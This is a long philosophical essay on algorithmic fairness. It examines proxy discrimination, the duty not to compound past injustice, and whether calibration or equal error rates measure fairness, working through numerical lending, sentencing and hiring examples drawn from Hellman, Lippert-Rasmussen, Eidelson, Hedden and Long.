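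The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a later paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that testing for discrimination is impossible. They say that any test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers seldom defend either. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and moral questions, and he sets redlining aside as a harder case. His defence therefore works well for names on CVs but doesn't settle the question for postcodes. An auditor can change the postcode on a loan application and see the score change, but must still decide whether the change is an effect of ethnicity.

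Metrics that compare groups rely on similar decisions, because someone has to label the groups. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, papers on algorithmic fairness use 14 schemes for classifying people by race. The choice of scheme can change the measured gap. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 20% of reliable black applicants and 5% of reliable white and Asian applicants. Comparing black with white applicants gives a gap of 15 percentage points. If there are as many reliable Asian applicants as black ones, comparing white with non-white applicants gives a gap of 7.5 points.

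The constructivist view causes more trouble for metrics that adjust for other traits. In the example town, the bank refuses 80% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants. Among applicants with the same postcode there is no gap, because the bank refuses everyone in South and nobody in North. An auditor who adjusts for postcode treats it as separate from ethnicity. If where people live is part of what their ethnicity means in that town, the adjustment removes part of what the auditor set out to measure. The raw rates still show how people with a given label fare, but calculating both gaps doesn't settle which one is the right measure of discrimination.

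### How much depends on the classification?

Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect can decide a legal case. Weerts and her co-authors note that EU law generally allows no objective justification for direct discrimination. The bank can defend refusing everyone in South as a proportionate way of limiting losses if the refusal is indirect discrimination, but usually not if it is direct, however well the postcode predicts default. In the United States, a proxy for race would face the heavy burden of justification that applies to race itself, instead of the lighter one for disparate impact.

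The choice of test also affects policies meant to help disadvantaged groups. Hellman discusses a college that prefers applicants whose parents have no degree, to admit more black and Latino students. In July 2025, the US Attorney General advised organisations receiving federal funds that neutral criteria can be unlawful proxies if they are designed to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. Under that test, the college's policy is more likely to be unlawful than that of a bank that never considered ethnicity. Hellman's own test gives the opposite result, because preferring these applicants does not express anything like what preferring applicants by race does.

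The classification matters much less if discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Davies and Douglas compare two sentencing tools, one that uses race openly and one that uses a perfect proxy for it. Both put the same people in the same risk categories, so they have the same effects on how long people spend in prison. On accounts that judge discrimination by such effects, including Lippert-Rasmussen's, the tools are therefore equally wrong in that respect. Using race openly may still cause more humiliation, because people can see it.

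Davies and Douglas also show that hiding race from a tool can hurt the group this was meant to protect. Suppose members of a racial group are poorer than average, which raises their risk of reoffending, but have stronger family ties, which lower it. A tool that considers only poverty will overstate their risk. Including race, or a perfect proxy for it, would correct the error and could lead to shorter sentences. On a harm-based account, a tool that discriminates directly could then be better than one that does not.

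Khaitan's theory has a similar implication, although applying it here is an inference. He places direct and indirect discrimination under a single duty. Whether the bank sorts by postcode or ethnicity, the 480 reliable minority borrowers in South lose the same loans, and their loss affects the gap between the groups. Someone who accepts either theory can still want the law to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, because a flat ban on obvious proxies may be easier to enforce than a case-by-case inquiry into results.

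Thomsen argues that even when a system discriminates badly, whether this is a reason not to use it depends on the alternatives. If judges would discriminate more than a sentencing tool, the tool's discrimination is no reason to go back to them, but it is a reason to switch to a less discriminatory tool if one is available. This gives the harm-based account a usable baseline for the bank. The bank has a reason to stop using postcodes if it could check each applicant's income instead and refuse fewer reliable people in South, but not if the only available alternative is a loan officer who would refuse more of them.

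## Is it wrong to act on accurate data shaped by past injustice?

If the bank checked incomes instead of postcodes, it could approve more of the reliable people in South. But if employers once kept the minority out of better-paid jobs, many of its members will earn less today and be more likely to default as a result. A model that uses accurate incomes will then refuse them more often. The bank hasn't misjudged these applicants, yet it seems to be disadvantaging them because of what employers did.

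### False records and true ones

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that changes the facts the data record. Arrest records, for example, are inaccurate because they leave out reoffenders whom the police never catch. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people released from prison reoffend in each of two groups, but police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 30% in the other. The records will show 120 reoffenders per 1,000 people in the first group and 60 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as twice as risky, although the risk is the same.

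Better measurement would shrink that gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the partial remedy of counting only arrests for violent crime, which researchers think biased policing affects less. Data can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Eidelson gives the example of a hospital that decides who needs extra care by predicting what each patient will cost. White patients tend to use more healthcare than other patients who are equally sick, so even accurate cost predictions would give white patients too much priority.

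The lending case is different. In the bank's original tables, half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. Suppose these rates are correct, and the whole gap exists because employers denied jobs to group A. More careful records would then only confirm the gap. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out in *Proceed with Caution* (2021) that a model based on such data can stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts, because the same unjust conditions shape both the details on an application and the applicant's real chance of default.

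Real data sets probably contain both inaccuracies and accurate records of unjust effects. Hellman expects inaccuracies to become less common as people collect data more carefully, so the accurate records would make up a growing share of the problem.

### The duty not to compound injustice

People usually think of past injustice as creating duties to compensate the victims or to build fairer institutions. Hellman argues that it also affects how others should treat the victims now. On her view, the fact that an act would compound an injustice is a reason against it. An act compounds an injustice if it meets two conditions:

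1. The actor takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting.
2. The act makes the harm of that injustice worse or entrenches it.

In one of her cases, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. The higher price accurately reflects her risk, since abused women are more likely to die during the policy, even if they leave their abusers. But by using the abuse to set the price, the insurer adds a financial cost to the harm Amy has already suffered.

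In another case, Aliyah went to a poor school because the state distributed funding unjustly, and an employer rejects her because she lacks the skills it requires. The employer has no interest in why she lacks them. Hellman still thinks the employer compounds the injustice, because it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them, knowing that schooling in its society is unfair. This is why Hellman's first condition includes the effects of an injustice.

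The duty not to compound injustice would cover far too much if it applied to every act that makes the effects of an injustice worse. Eidelson recounts an example of Hellman's in which someone opens a business near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The newcomer makes the consequences of the robbery worse, but he compounds the injustice only if he opens there because of the robbery or the difficulties it caused.

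Hellman also describes a loan applicant, Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him as a black man. His lender knows that judging people by income excludes many black applicants, so it switches to credit history, health and marital status. This may change little, because low pay can damage a credit record, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The lender would still be refusing Darnell because of what employers did to him. Hellman therefore wants designers to look deliberately for predictors that past injustice has affected less. She thinks machine learning might find some, but only if someone sets it that task.

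A lender can rarely prove what caused an applicant's low income. Hellman argues that the lender should act on the best evidence it has, and that its reason not to compound an injustice weakens as the injustice becomes a less likely cause.

### When other reasons are stronger

Hellman holds that the reason against compounding injustice can be outweighed. She asks whether someone must stay with an abusive partner because he was once a victim of abuse himself. Leaving would add to the harm he has suffered, which is a reason to stay, but the danger of staying outweighs it.

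She thinks the insurer in Amy's case should charge the usual rate and spread the cost among its customers. If one customer in fifty would otherwise have paid an extra £300, it could raise everyone's premium by £6. But an insurer that did this alone could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so she suggests a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

Employers and lenders may have stronger competing reasons, and Hellman accepts that the duty might help only applicants who fall just short. In the bank example, the bank earns £2,000 on a repaid loan and loses £6,000 on a default, so lending to Darnell would cost it £400 on average if his risk of default were 30%, and £2,800 if it were 60%. The duty could plausibly justify the smaller loss but not the larger one.

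She sees the same balancing in indirect discrimination laws, which let employers defend a practice as a business necessity. Direct discrimination by race or sex often compounds injustice too, but it is more likely to demean people, so she thinks a legal system can reasonably treat it more strictly.

### Lippert-Rasmussen's rival explanation

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* (2022) argues that the duty not to compound injustice is appealing partly because of a different duty, which he calls the proportionality duty. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen describe this as a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. On his view, when a tool such as COMPAS wrongs black Americans by compounding injustice, it does so either because using it is disrespectful or because using it breaches the proportionality duty.

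Two hypothetical policies show how the duties differ. In the first, a bank saves money by closing its highest-rent branches, and most of these happen to be where group A lives. Past employment discrimination played no part in the bank's reasons, so the bank does not compound that injustice, but the closures disproportionately burden group A. In the second, a bank refuses the poorest 30% of applicants within each group. It compounds an injustice when it refuses someone whose pay is low because of discrimination, even though it does not refuse group A at a higher rate. Someone who objects only to the branch closures has reason to prefer Lippert-Rasmussen's explanation.

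Amy's case can't settle the dispute, because the insurer seems to breach both duties. Abuse victims are already unjustly disadvantaged, and only they pay the higher price.

Lippert-Rasmussen also distinguishes several versions of the duty not to compound injustice, and argues that on some of them, people who use algorithms rarely breach it. A strict version, on which the actor's reason must be the injustice itself, would plausibly have this result. Amy's insurer would breach the duty, but a lender who refuses everyone with a score above 25% would not, because its reason is the score. On a very loose version, which counts any fact with an unjust cause somewhere in its history, lenders would breach the duty constantly. Hellman's "immediate" effects are meant to fall between these extremes, but Darnell's marital status is already a few steps removed from the employers who turned him away.

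His most important objection is that people can compound injustice without disrespect. A careful bank's managers might deplore what employers did to Darnell, give his interests full weight, and still conclude that the bank can't afford to make the loan. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that if the refusal is wrong, the proportionality duty fully explains why.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, offers an explanation that applies more easily to individuals. He thinks we can better explain the intuitions behind Hellman's view with a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice.

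Suppose instead that the bank refuses Darnell because it has already made all the loans it can afford this month. He is just as poor and loses just as much, so the duty not to add to his harm counts equally against this refusal. Hellman's duty does not count against it, because Darnell's low pay played no part in the decision. Lippert-Rasmussen seems right that Darnell's situation makes either refusal worse. But when his low pay is the reason, Darnell can also complain that the same discrimination has now deprived him of both a career and a home. If that complaint has weight of its own, Lippert-Rasmussen needs the additional duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice, which is close to the duty Hellman defends.

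### Eidelson on patterned inequality

Eidelson also doubts that compounding is a distinct wrong. He suspects that Amy's case is troubling partly because she is already badly off and partly because the insurer, by treating abuse as just another actuarial variable, can seem to accept it as tolerable.

That concern is weaker when a decision-maker uses a trait that would matter even in a just world. Eidelson imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test before deciding whether to release them early. One prisoner does badly because he suffered abuse as a child. The state cares whether he is prone to violence, whatever the cause, so Eidelson thinks it owes him the same as other prisoners who are equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for their situation. A lender's interest in income seems similar, since lenders in a just society would ask about it too.

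In a published reply that Eidelson quotes, Hellman argues that compounding injustice is wrong regardless of what it expresses, and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. She accepts that racial patterns of inequality are harmful, but denies that this harm fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction. Aliyah's case gives her some support, because an employer who knows why applicants lack a skill can choose how strictly to require it. But Eidelson can reply that this choice matters because of how it affects Aliyah and people like her, whatever happened at her school.

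His own objection concerns what he calls patterned inequality, in which the people who are worse off come disproportionately from one socially salient group. He describes several ways in which such a pattern does more damage than equally large inequalities spread at random:

- *Stereotypes can confirm themselves.* If employers expect members of a group to lack training, its members have less reason to train.
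- *Disadvantage spreads through social networks.* Where people live and socialise mainly within their own group, one person's lost job also leaves friends and relatives with fewer useful contacts.
- *Stigma reduces sympathy.* Eidelson contrasts how American society responded to crack use in black communities with how it responded to opioid use in white ones.

Accurate lending decisions can prolong a group's disadvantage from past injustice. Eidelson thinks the objection to this would hold even if a decision-maker knew exactly who would perform best, because past disadvantage would still leave fewer members of the group among the best performers. Real predictions make the problem worse because, as with Grant's evidentiary unfairness, reliable members of the group are harder to identify.

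Eidelson argues that the case for reducing a racial inequality would be just as strong if the same inequality had come about innocently. The case does depend on whether changing the decisions would help. He imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria, and many of the new borrowers default and end up worse off. Suppose the bank lends to another 100 people with a 30% risk of default, and each repaid loan is worth £2,000 to the borrower. If a default costs a borrower £3,000, the group can expect to gain £50,000 in total. If it costs £6,000, they can expect to lose £40,000, and Eidelson's concern would be a reason to keep the original criteria unless the loans had other benefits.

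### The same risk, with different histories

Suppose Darnell applies to the bank for a loan that would be good for him on balance, and his risk of default is 30%. Hellman, Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson can each give a reason against refusing him. For Hellman, the bank would be carrying forward what employers did. For Lippert-Rasmussen, it would be harming someone who is already unjustly worse off. For Eidelson, it would be helping sustain a racial pattern that harms many people.

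Owen has the same income and risk as Darnell. He is white, and he is poor because a flood destroyed his workshop. Nobody wronged him, so Hellman's duty gives the bank no reason to make an exception. But she is less sure about misfortune in general. She describes Brett, a prisoner whose father and brother are also in prison, and allows that a state might have a reason not to count that against him. If she extended the duty to all misfortune, Owen would have the same claim as Darnell, but her theory would no longer treat injustice as special.

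Lippert-Rasmussen's duty covers Owen only if being worse off through bad luck is itself unjust, which many egalitarians believe. Eidelson's objection doesn't cover Owen, because refusing him adds nothing to a racial pattern. Eidelson does think people should avoid making things worse for those who are undeservedly badly off, which applies to both Owen and Darnell. He adds that when the law protects people like Darnell but not others in equal need, the reason is that helping people like Darnell also weakens the racial pattern, not that the others deserve less help.

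Hellman and Eidelson agree about Darnell and mostly agree about Owen, but they disagree about Grace. She belongs to Darnell's racial group, though her poverty comes entirely from the flood that ruined Owen. Apart from Hellman's verdict on Darnell, the verdicts below are inferences.

| Reason against refusal | Darnell | Owen | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding injustice (Hellman) | Yes | No, unless misfortune counts too | No, unless misfortune counts too |
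| Added harm to the unjustly worse off (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Yes | Only if bad luck makes his position unjust | Only if bad luck makes her position unjust |
| Racially patterned inequality (Eidelson) | Yes | No | Yes |

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach draw a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. They describe a single mother whose career suffered because she had no affordable childcare, and a couple who live in a district that lenders once redlined. An accurate model treats these three people the same as a fourth applicant who poses a similar risk but has not faced such injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this violates the principle of treating like cases alike, because the applicants differ in a morally relevant way. This would give Darnell a complaint about the procedure itself. But Owen could reply that the bank judged them both on the relevant question, whether they were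 likely to repay.

### The fit with Khaitan and with a harm-based account

Eidelson's view is the closest to Khaitan's. Both are concerned with lasting gaps between groups because of how those gaps affect people's lives, whether or not the gaps began in injustice. Both can therefore explain why a minimum height for prison guards should count as indirect sex discrimination, by its effect on women's position. Eidelson notes that Hellman's duty does not explain this, because the difference in height between women and men was not caused by injustice. Khaitan differs from Eidelson in giving each person a duty she can enforce in her own name. Eidelson's argument protects Darnell because his prospects are tied to a wider social problem, while Hellman's gives him a more personal complaint.

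A harm-based account fits best with Lippert-Rasmussen's duty not to add to the harm of people who are already worse off, but the fit isn't exact. Under his 2013 principle, if Darnell and Owen are equally deserving and both fall from 25 units of welfare to 16, the loss of moral value is the same. The word "unjustly" in his later duty goes beyond that principle, as does his view that compounding can be wrong because it is disrespectful.

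A supporter of the harm-based account can still treat Darnell's refusal as worse than Owen's by counting the effects that Eidelson describes. If refusing Darnell reinforces a stereotype or leaves his relatives with fewer opportunities, it harms other people, many of whom are badly off themselves. But the supporter then has to accept that the money should be spent elsewhere if it would do more good there. Eidelson points out that an employer might help the worst-off more by keeping a test that excludes many disadvantaged applicants and spending the savings on people too poor to come close to qualifying. Similarly, lending to 100 applicants like Darnell would cost the bank £40,000, and on a harm-based account the bank should refuse them all if giving that money to people who could never apply for a mortgage would do more good.

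## Do the theories support calibration or equal error rates?

A bank also has to choose which statistical criteria its model should meet. If one group defaults at a higher rate than another, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds. One response is to look for a compromise. Some philosophers instead ask whether both kinds of metric measure fairness, and several conclude that only calibration, or something close to it, does. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) contends that one of their arguments also counts against calibration.

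### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests the metrics on a case in which nothing unfair happens. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. The algorithm ignores which room each person is in, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

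Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, lands heads (TP) | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted tails, lands heads (FN) | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails (FP) | 3 | 4 |
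| Predicted tails, lands tails (TN) | 7 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm fails equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity because room B has more close calls, but its scores are still calibrated. Hedden considers eleven metrics and shows that such an algorithm can violate ten of them at once, even when base rates are equal. Since the algorithm is perfectly fair, he concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

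Calibration within groups is the only criterion Hedden doesn't rule out as necessary for fairness, and he says only that it is "perhaps" necessary. He adds that if it failed, the same score would support different conclusions about people in different groups, which seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness.

One objection is that rooms are not like races. Hedden agrees that nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and that being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. But he argues that if a metric is violated in even one fair case, fairness doesn't require it. That is correct if the metric is meant to apply to every way of grouping people. If someone claims only that error rates must be equal between groups such as races, random rooms are not a counterexample. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises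 a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three colleagues, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

### Filbert's complaint

Robert Long intends his argument against equal error rates to cover race as well. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) describes a teacher who grades papers A or B in two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2. In each section 80% of those Bs are correct, which is 8 papers in Section 1 and 16 in Section 2.

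Count an undeserved B as a false positive. The false positive rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%, in Section 1, and 4 out of 10, or 40%, in Section 2. A student called Filbert, who deserved an A in Section 2 and got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, since a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in either. He generalises the point in three premises:

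1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer that they had belonged to the group with the lower rate.
2. If an inequality in some metric gives them no such reason, it gives them no complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If no member of the group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to them.

It follows that unequal false positive rates do not by themselves make a procedure unfair.

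Whether the first premise is true depends on what stays the same when we imagine Filbert in Section 1. If his grade stays the same, the chance that it is wrong is 20% in both sections. If what he deserved stays the same, his risk of a wrong grade falls from 40% to 10%, and he has good reason to wish he had been there. If he hands in the same paper to a teacher who ignores sections, he gets the same B.

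Long says the grading procedure is the same in both sections, which suggests that this last comparison is the intended one. The premise is then true, but only because of that stipulation. If the teacher's mistakes depend on the paper alone, then, luck aside, the A papers in Section 2 must have looked more like B papers than those in Section 1 did. If the teacher was harsher on A papers in Section 2, Filbert does have a complaint. We can't tell which of these happened from the fact that 80% of the Bs were correct in each section.

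The comparison is harder to make for race. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that a black defendant would probably also have had better schooling and a safer neighbourhood if he had been white. He thinks Long can reply that procedural fairness concerns only how a court would have treated a white defendant with the same file. If so, Long's argument shows that unequal false positive rates need not come from the scoring, but it doesn't settle whether injustice affected what is in the file.

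Long thinks that fairness requires calibration once decision-makers have chosen appropriate cut-offs. Suppose judges detain everyone who scores 8, and 80% of white defendants with that score would be rearrested but only 60% of black defendants. A black defendant who scores 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white one. Long argues that this is equivalent to openly detaining black defendants at a lower level of risk.

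### Job Market

In Lippert-Rasmussen's main case, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past sexism kept women from getting the experience the job requires, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A committee reads the applications and correctly identifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women. A "positive" here is a judgment that an applicant is qualified, so it is good for the applicant.

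| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, judged qualified (TP) | 162 | 18 |
| Qualified, judged unqualified (FN) | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified, judged qualified (FP) | 32 | 48 |
| Unqualified, judged unqualified (TN) | 288 | 432 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 27% |

The committee satisfies equalised odds and badly fails predictive parity. Yet researchers who sent it identical CVs under men's and women's names would find no bias, because changing an applicant's sex would not change any verdict. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree with the researchers, and would not see fairness as a reason to make up for the difference by hiring a larger share of the men judged qualified.

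Northpointe's defence of COMPAS implies the opposite, since it treats the fact that a rating predicts equally well for both races as the test of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this property calibration, though for a yes-or-no verdict it is the same as predictive parity. He sets out three claims, any two of which rule out the third:

1. A lack of calibration does not make hiring unfairly biased.
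2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. A lack of calibration does make sentencing unfairly biased.

To defend the first claim, he imagines that the committee gives every man five extra points. Men would then have an advantage over equally qualified women, but the verdict "qualified" might still be correct more often for men. If a lack of calibration were unfair bias, men could still complain of bias against them, which is hard to believe. He adds that calibrating the committee would benefit men whom it now judges unqualified, and 288 of those 306 men really are unqualified.

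He defends the second claim by arguing that several differences between the two settings don't matter. One is that a computer helps to decide sentences, while people decide whom to hire. If an employer filled one post by committee and another by computer, and the two reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be incredible for only one process to be unfair. Another is that prison harms people and a job benefits them. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that avoiding a long sentence is also a benefit, and that we wouldn't change our minds about the committee if the job turned out to be a bad one. It also doesn't seem to matter that courts belong to the state, because the committee would be just as fair if it worked for a government department.

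These replies are reasonable, but they deal with the differences one at a time, and several might matter together. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that his defence is inconclusive, but he thinks the burden of proof is on those who want different standards for the two settings.

Lippert-Rasmussen uses Long's premises to reject the remaining claim, the third. An unqualified man whom the committee turned down might complain that women judged qualified are more often unqualified than men judged qualified, so he was denied an equal chance of a mistake in his favour. But if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of such a mistake would still have been 10%. He therefore has no reason to prefer being a woman and, by Long's premises, no complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests replacing the third claim with a weaker one, that a lack of calibration makes sentencing unfair unless different base rates explain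 it.

Long and Lippert-Rasmussen can both seem right because they hold different things fixed.

| What stays the same | Risk of error in Filbert's course | Risk of error in Job Market |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict (a B, or "qualified") | 20% in both sections | 16% for men, 73% for women |
| The truth (an A paper, or an unqualified applicant) | 10% in Section 1, 40% in Section 2 | 10% for both sexes |
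| The whole paper or application | The same in both sections | The same for both sexes |

The top row makes calibration look important, because a decision-maker sees the verdict and wants to know how far to trust it. A person who knows the truth about herself will care more about the second row, which supports equal error rates. In the bottom row, neither unequal calibration nor unequal error rates give anyone a complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this may be unsurprising if fairness is about the chances each individual faces, because both metrics describe groups.

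### From verdicts to scores

Job Market doesn't directly refute Hedden, who already denies that fairness requires predictive parity. Long's grading example has a similar limit. The teacher's Bs are equally reliable in the two sections, but 18 of the 20 As in Section 1 are correct, compared with only 6 of the 10 in Section 2.

To test calibration itself, we can extend Job Market by having the committee report the probability that each applicant is qualified. It judges 260 applicants qualified, and 180 of them are. If it ignores sex, it should give each of the 260 a score of 69%, which is too low for the men and far too high for the women. To calibrate its scores within each sex, it would have to give 84% to the men and 27% to women with equally good applications. An employer who hired only people more likely than not to be qualified would then hire none of the women, including the 18 who are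 qualified.

Hedden discusses a similar conflict in which the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room. If calibration and blindness to groups cannot both be necessary, Hedden would rather give up blindness. That choice is much harder to accept when 18 qualified women would lose a job because of their sex than when it only affects coins in rooms.

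Better evidence would help, and Hedden thinks such conflicts often give us a reason to collect it. If the committee used a work test that was right about 99% of qualified applicants and 99% of unqualified ones, 98% of the men who passed and 80% of the women who passed would be qualified. The employer could then hire from both groups without considering anyone's sex.

Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that we should judge hiring and sentencing by the same standard, but less sure which of the three claims to reject. He does not argue that judges should adjust scores by race, since preventing crime and maintaining political legitimacy also matter. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness, but that a lack of calibration may still be a good sign of unfairness when base rates don't explain it.

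The 2023 chapter goes further in its last sentence, claiming that it is hard to see how equalising error rates could fail to serve fairness, at least in principle. This doesn't follow from the claim that fairness doesn't require calibration, which removes one objection to equalising error rates but doesn't give us a reason to equalise them. Lippert-Rasmussen himself calls Long's argument against requiring equal error rates forceful.

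### The search for a single metric

Hinsch thinks procedural fairness has one correct formal test. A system passes if its favourable and unfavourable predictions are each equally reliable in every demographic group. In 2023 he used error rates as the measure of fairness, but he now says this was a mistake.

His main argument is that decision-makers can't know which people a false positive rate applies to. In lending, the rate describes the risk to people who would repay, but a bank uses a model precisely because it can't tell who they are. Hinsch accepts that people sometimes know more about themselves than decision-makers do. An airline passenger, for example, may know that he isn't carrying a bomb when the security staff don't. But Hinsch denies that the staff must always act on what the passenger knows. He is right about whom the staff may search, but an auditor who later sees the results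 can still ask how often they searched innocent passengers from each group.

Hinsch also argues that unequal error rates are ambiguous, because they may reflect either a biased model or different base rates, whereas predictive values show which. But base rates affect predictive values too. The committee in Job Market is equally good at assessing men and women, and its predictive values differ only because fewer of the women are qualified. Hinsch's test even seems to imply that the committee discriminates against men, because 6% of the men it judges unqualified are in fact qualified, compared with 0.5% of the women. This is a strong reason to doubt that fairness always requires equal predictive values.

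A single test would help prevent the "fairness shopping" that Hinsch worries about, in which developers pick whichever metric suits their commercial interests. That is a good reason for regulators to choose a metric in advance, but it isn't a reason to prefer any particular metric. Hinsch also thinks his test doesn't cover everything that matters, because even a procedurally fair system can be unjust if it burdens people disproportionately or contributes to an unjust distribution across society.

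In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another metric, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If 50% of group A and 20% of group B would default, their average scores should differ by 30 percentage points. Eva thinks any difference in how a system treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups themselves. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration, so calibrated scores always satisfy it, but that it still conflicts with equalised odds except in trivial cases.

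Base rate tracking is very weak on its own. A bank could give a score of 100% to all 500 people in group A who would repay and to 200 of those in group B, and zero to everyone else. The average scores would be exactly 50% and 20%, although every defaulter scored zero. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva claims only that base rate tracking is at least necessary for fairness, so this case isn't a counterexample to that claim. Job Market is more of a problem for it. If "qualified" counts as a score of 100% and "unqualified" as zero, the average scores of men and women differ by 26 points, while their base rates differ by 32. If the committee is fair, then fairness doesn't require base rate tracking either.

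Eva has his own case against calibration, which Hu (2024) describes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. In the example, an algorithm predicts drivers' risk from their credit scores. Among drivers with a predicted risk of 5%, the real risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old, so the algorithm overstates the risk of the old drivers more. At higher predicted risks, the error favours the old. Eva thinks these errors offset each other, so the algorithm is fair to both age groups despite being miscalibrated. Hu replies that an old driver with good credit gains nothing when the algorithm errs in favour of an old driver with bad credit.

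Hu also challenges the main argument for calibration, which is that equal scores then mean the same thing whoever receives them. Her example is Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. The model is calibrated by race and by age, so 80% of white people who score 8 have the predicted outcome, as do 80% of 20-year-olds with that score. But among people who score 8, only 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20 have the outcome. The calibration figures don't determine which of these percentages is Emily's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the model by sex as well would not solve it, because an imperfect model is always miscalibrated for some group, even if that group is just the people it got wrong.

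Hu's argument undermines the idea that calibration guarantees anything to individual applicants. A bank with a calibrated model can still make the weaker claim that, on average, it does not overstate the risk of black applicants compared with white ones, but Hu thinks this is little comfort to the person being scored.

Other researchers are still looking for a metric that avoids the conflict. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) introduce one called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning can be satisfied together with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

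### Metrics as evidence

Failing a metric *constitutes* unfairness if the failure is itself unfair, whatever the cause, and only *indicates* unfairness if it is a reason to suspect something else, such as biased records, just as a high temperature is a reason to suspect illness. If unequal error rates are only an indicator, a bank that adjusts its cut-offs until the rates match may leave the real problem in place and make it harder to find.

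In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends an indicator of this kind. She argues that predictive values bear on what we should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because wrongly convicting someone is much worse than wrongly holding him liable. Hellman therefore divides a system's false positive rate by its false negative rate to see how it trades one kind of error against the other. With ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though someone had decided that wrongly rating a person as dangerous matters less when that person is black.

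Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. The bank in the original tables, for example, could have produced its results with calibrated scores and a single cut-off, giving each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups. Yet its ratio is 1 for group A (20% divided by 20%) and 0.25 for group B (5% divided by 20%). An auditor who compared the numbers of mistakes instead of the rates would find 100 of each kind in group A and 40 of each kind in group B, and see nothing suspicious.

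Hellman thinks that a ratio of false positives to false negatives that differs between groups is a reason to investigate, especially when one of the groups was mistreated in the past. The people who run the system then have reason to spend more on checking their data and to ask whether they are compounding an earlier injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King take a similar approach. They think fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group, and they treat differences in this ratio as prima facie evidence that decision-makers do not. This view is close to Eidelson's account of disrespect and has the same problem, because error rates are indirect evidence of what decision-makers cared about.

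Belief and action are harder to separate than Hellman's distinction suggests. In Long's example, judges who don't know that a score of 8 overstates black defendants' risk will detain too many of them. Hellman allows that unequal predictive accuracy can be unfair, depending on whom the inaccuracy hurts, so calibration can be a useful indicator too. Hedden likewise accepts that failing the metrics he rejects may be some evidence of unfairness.

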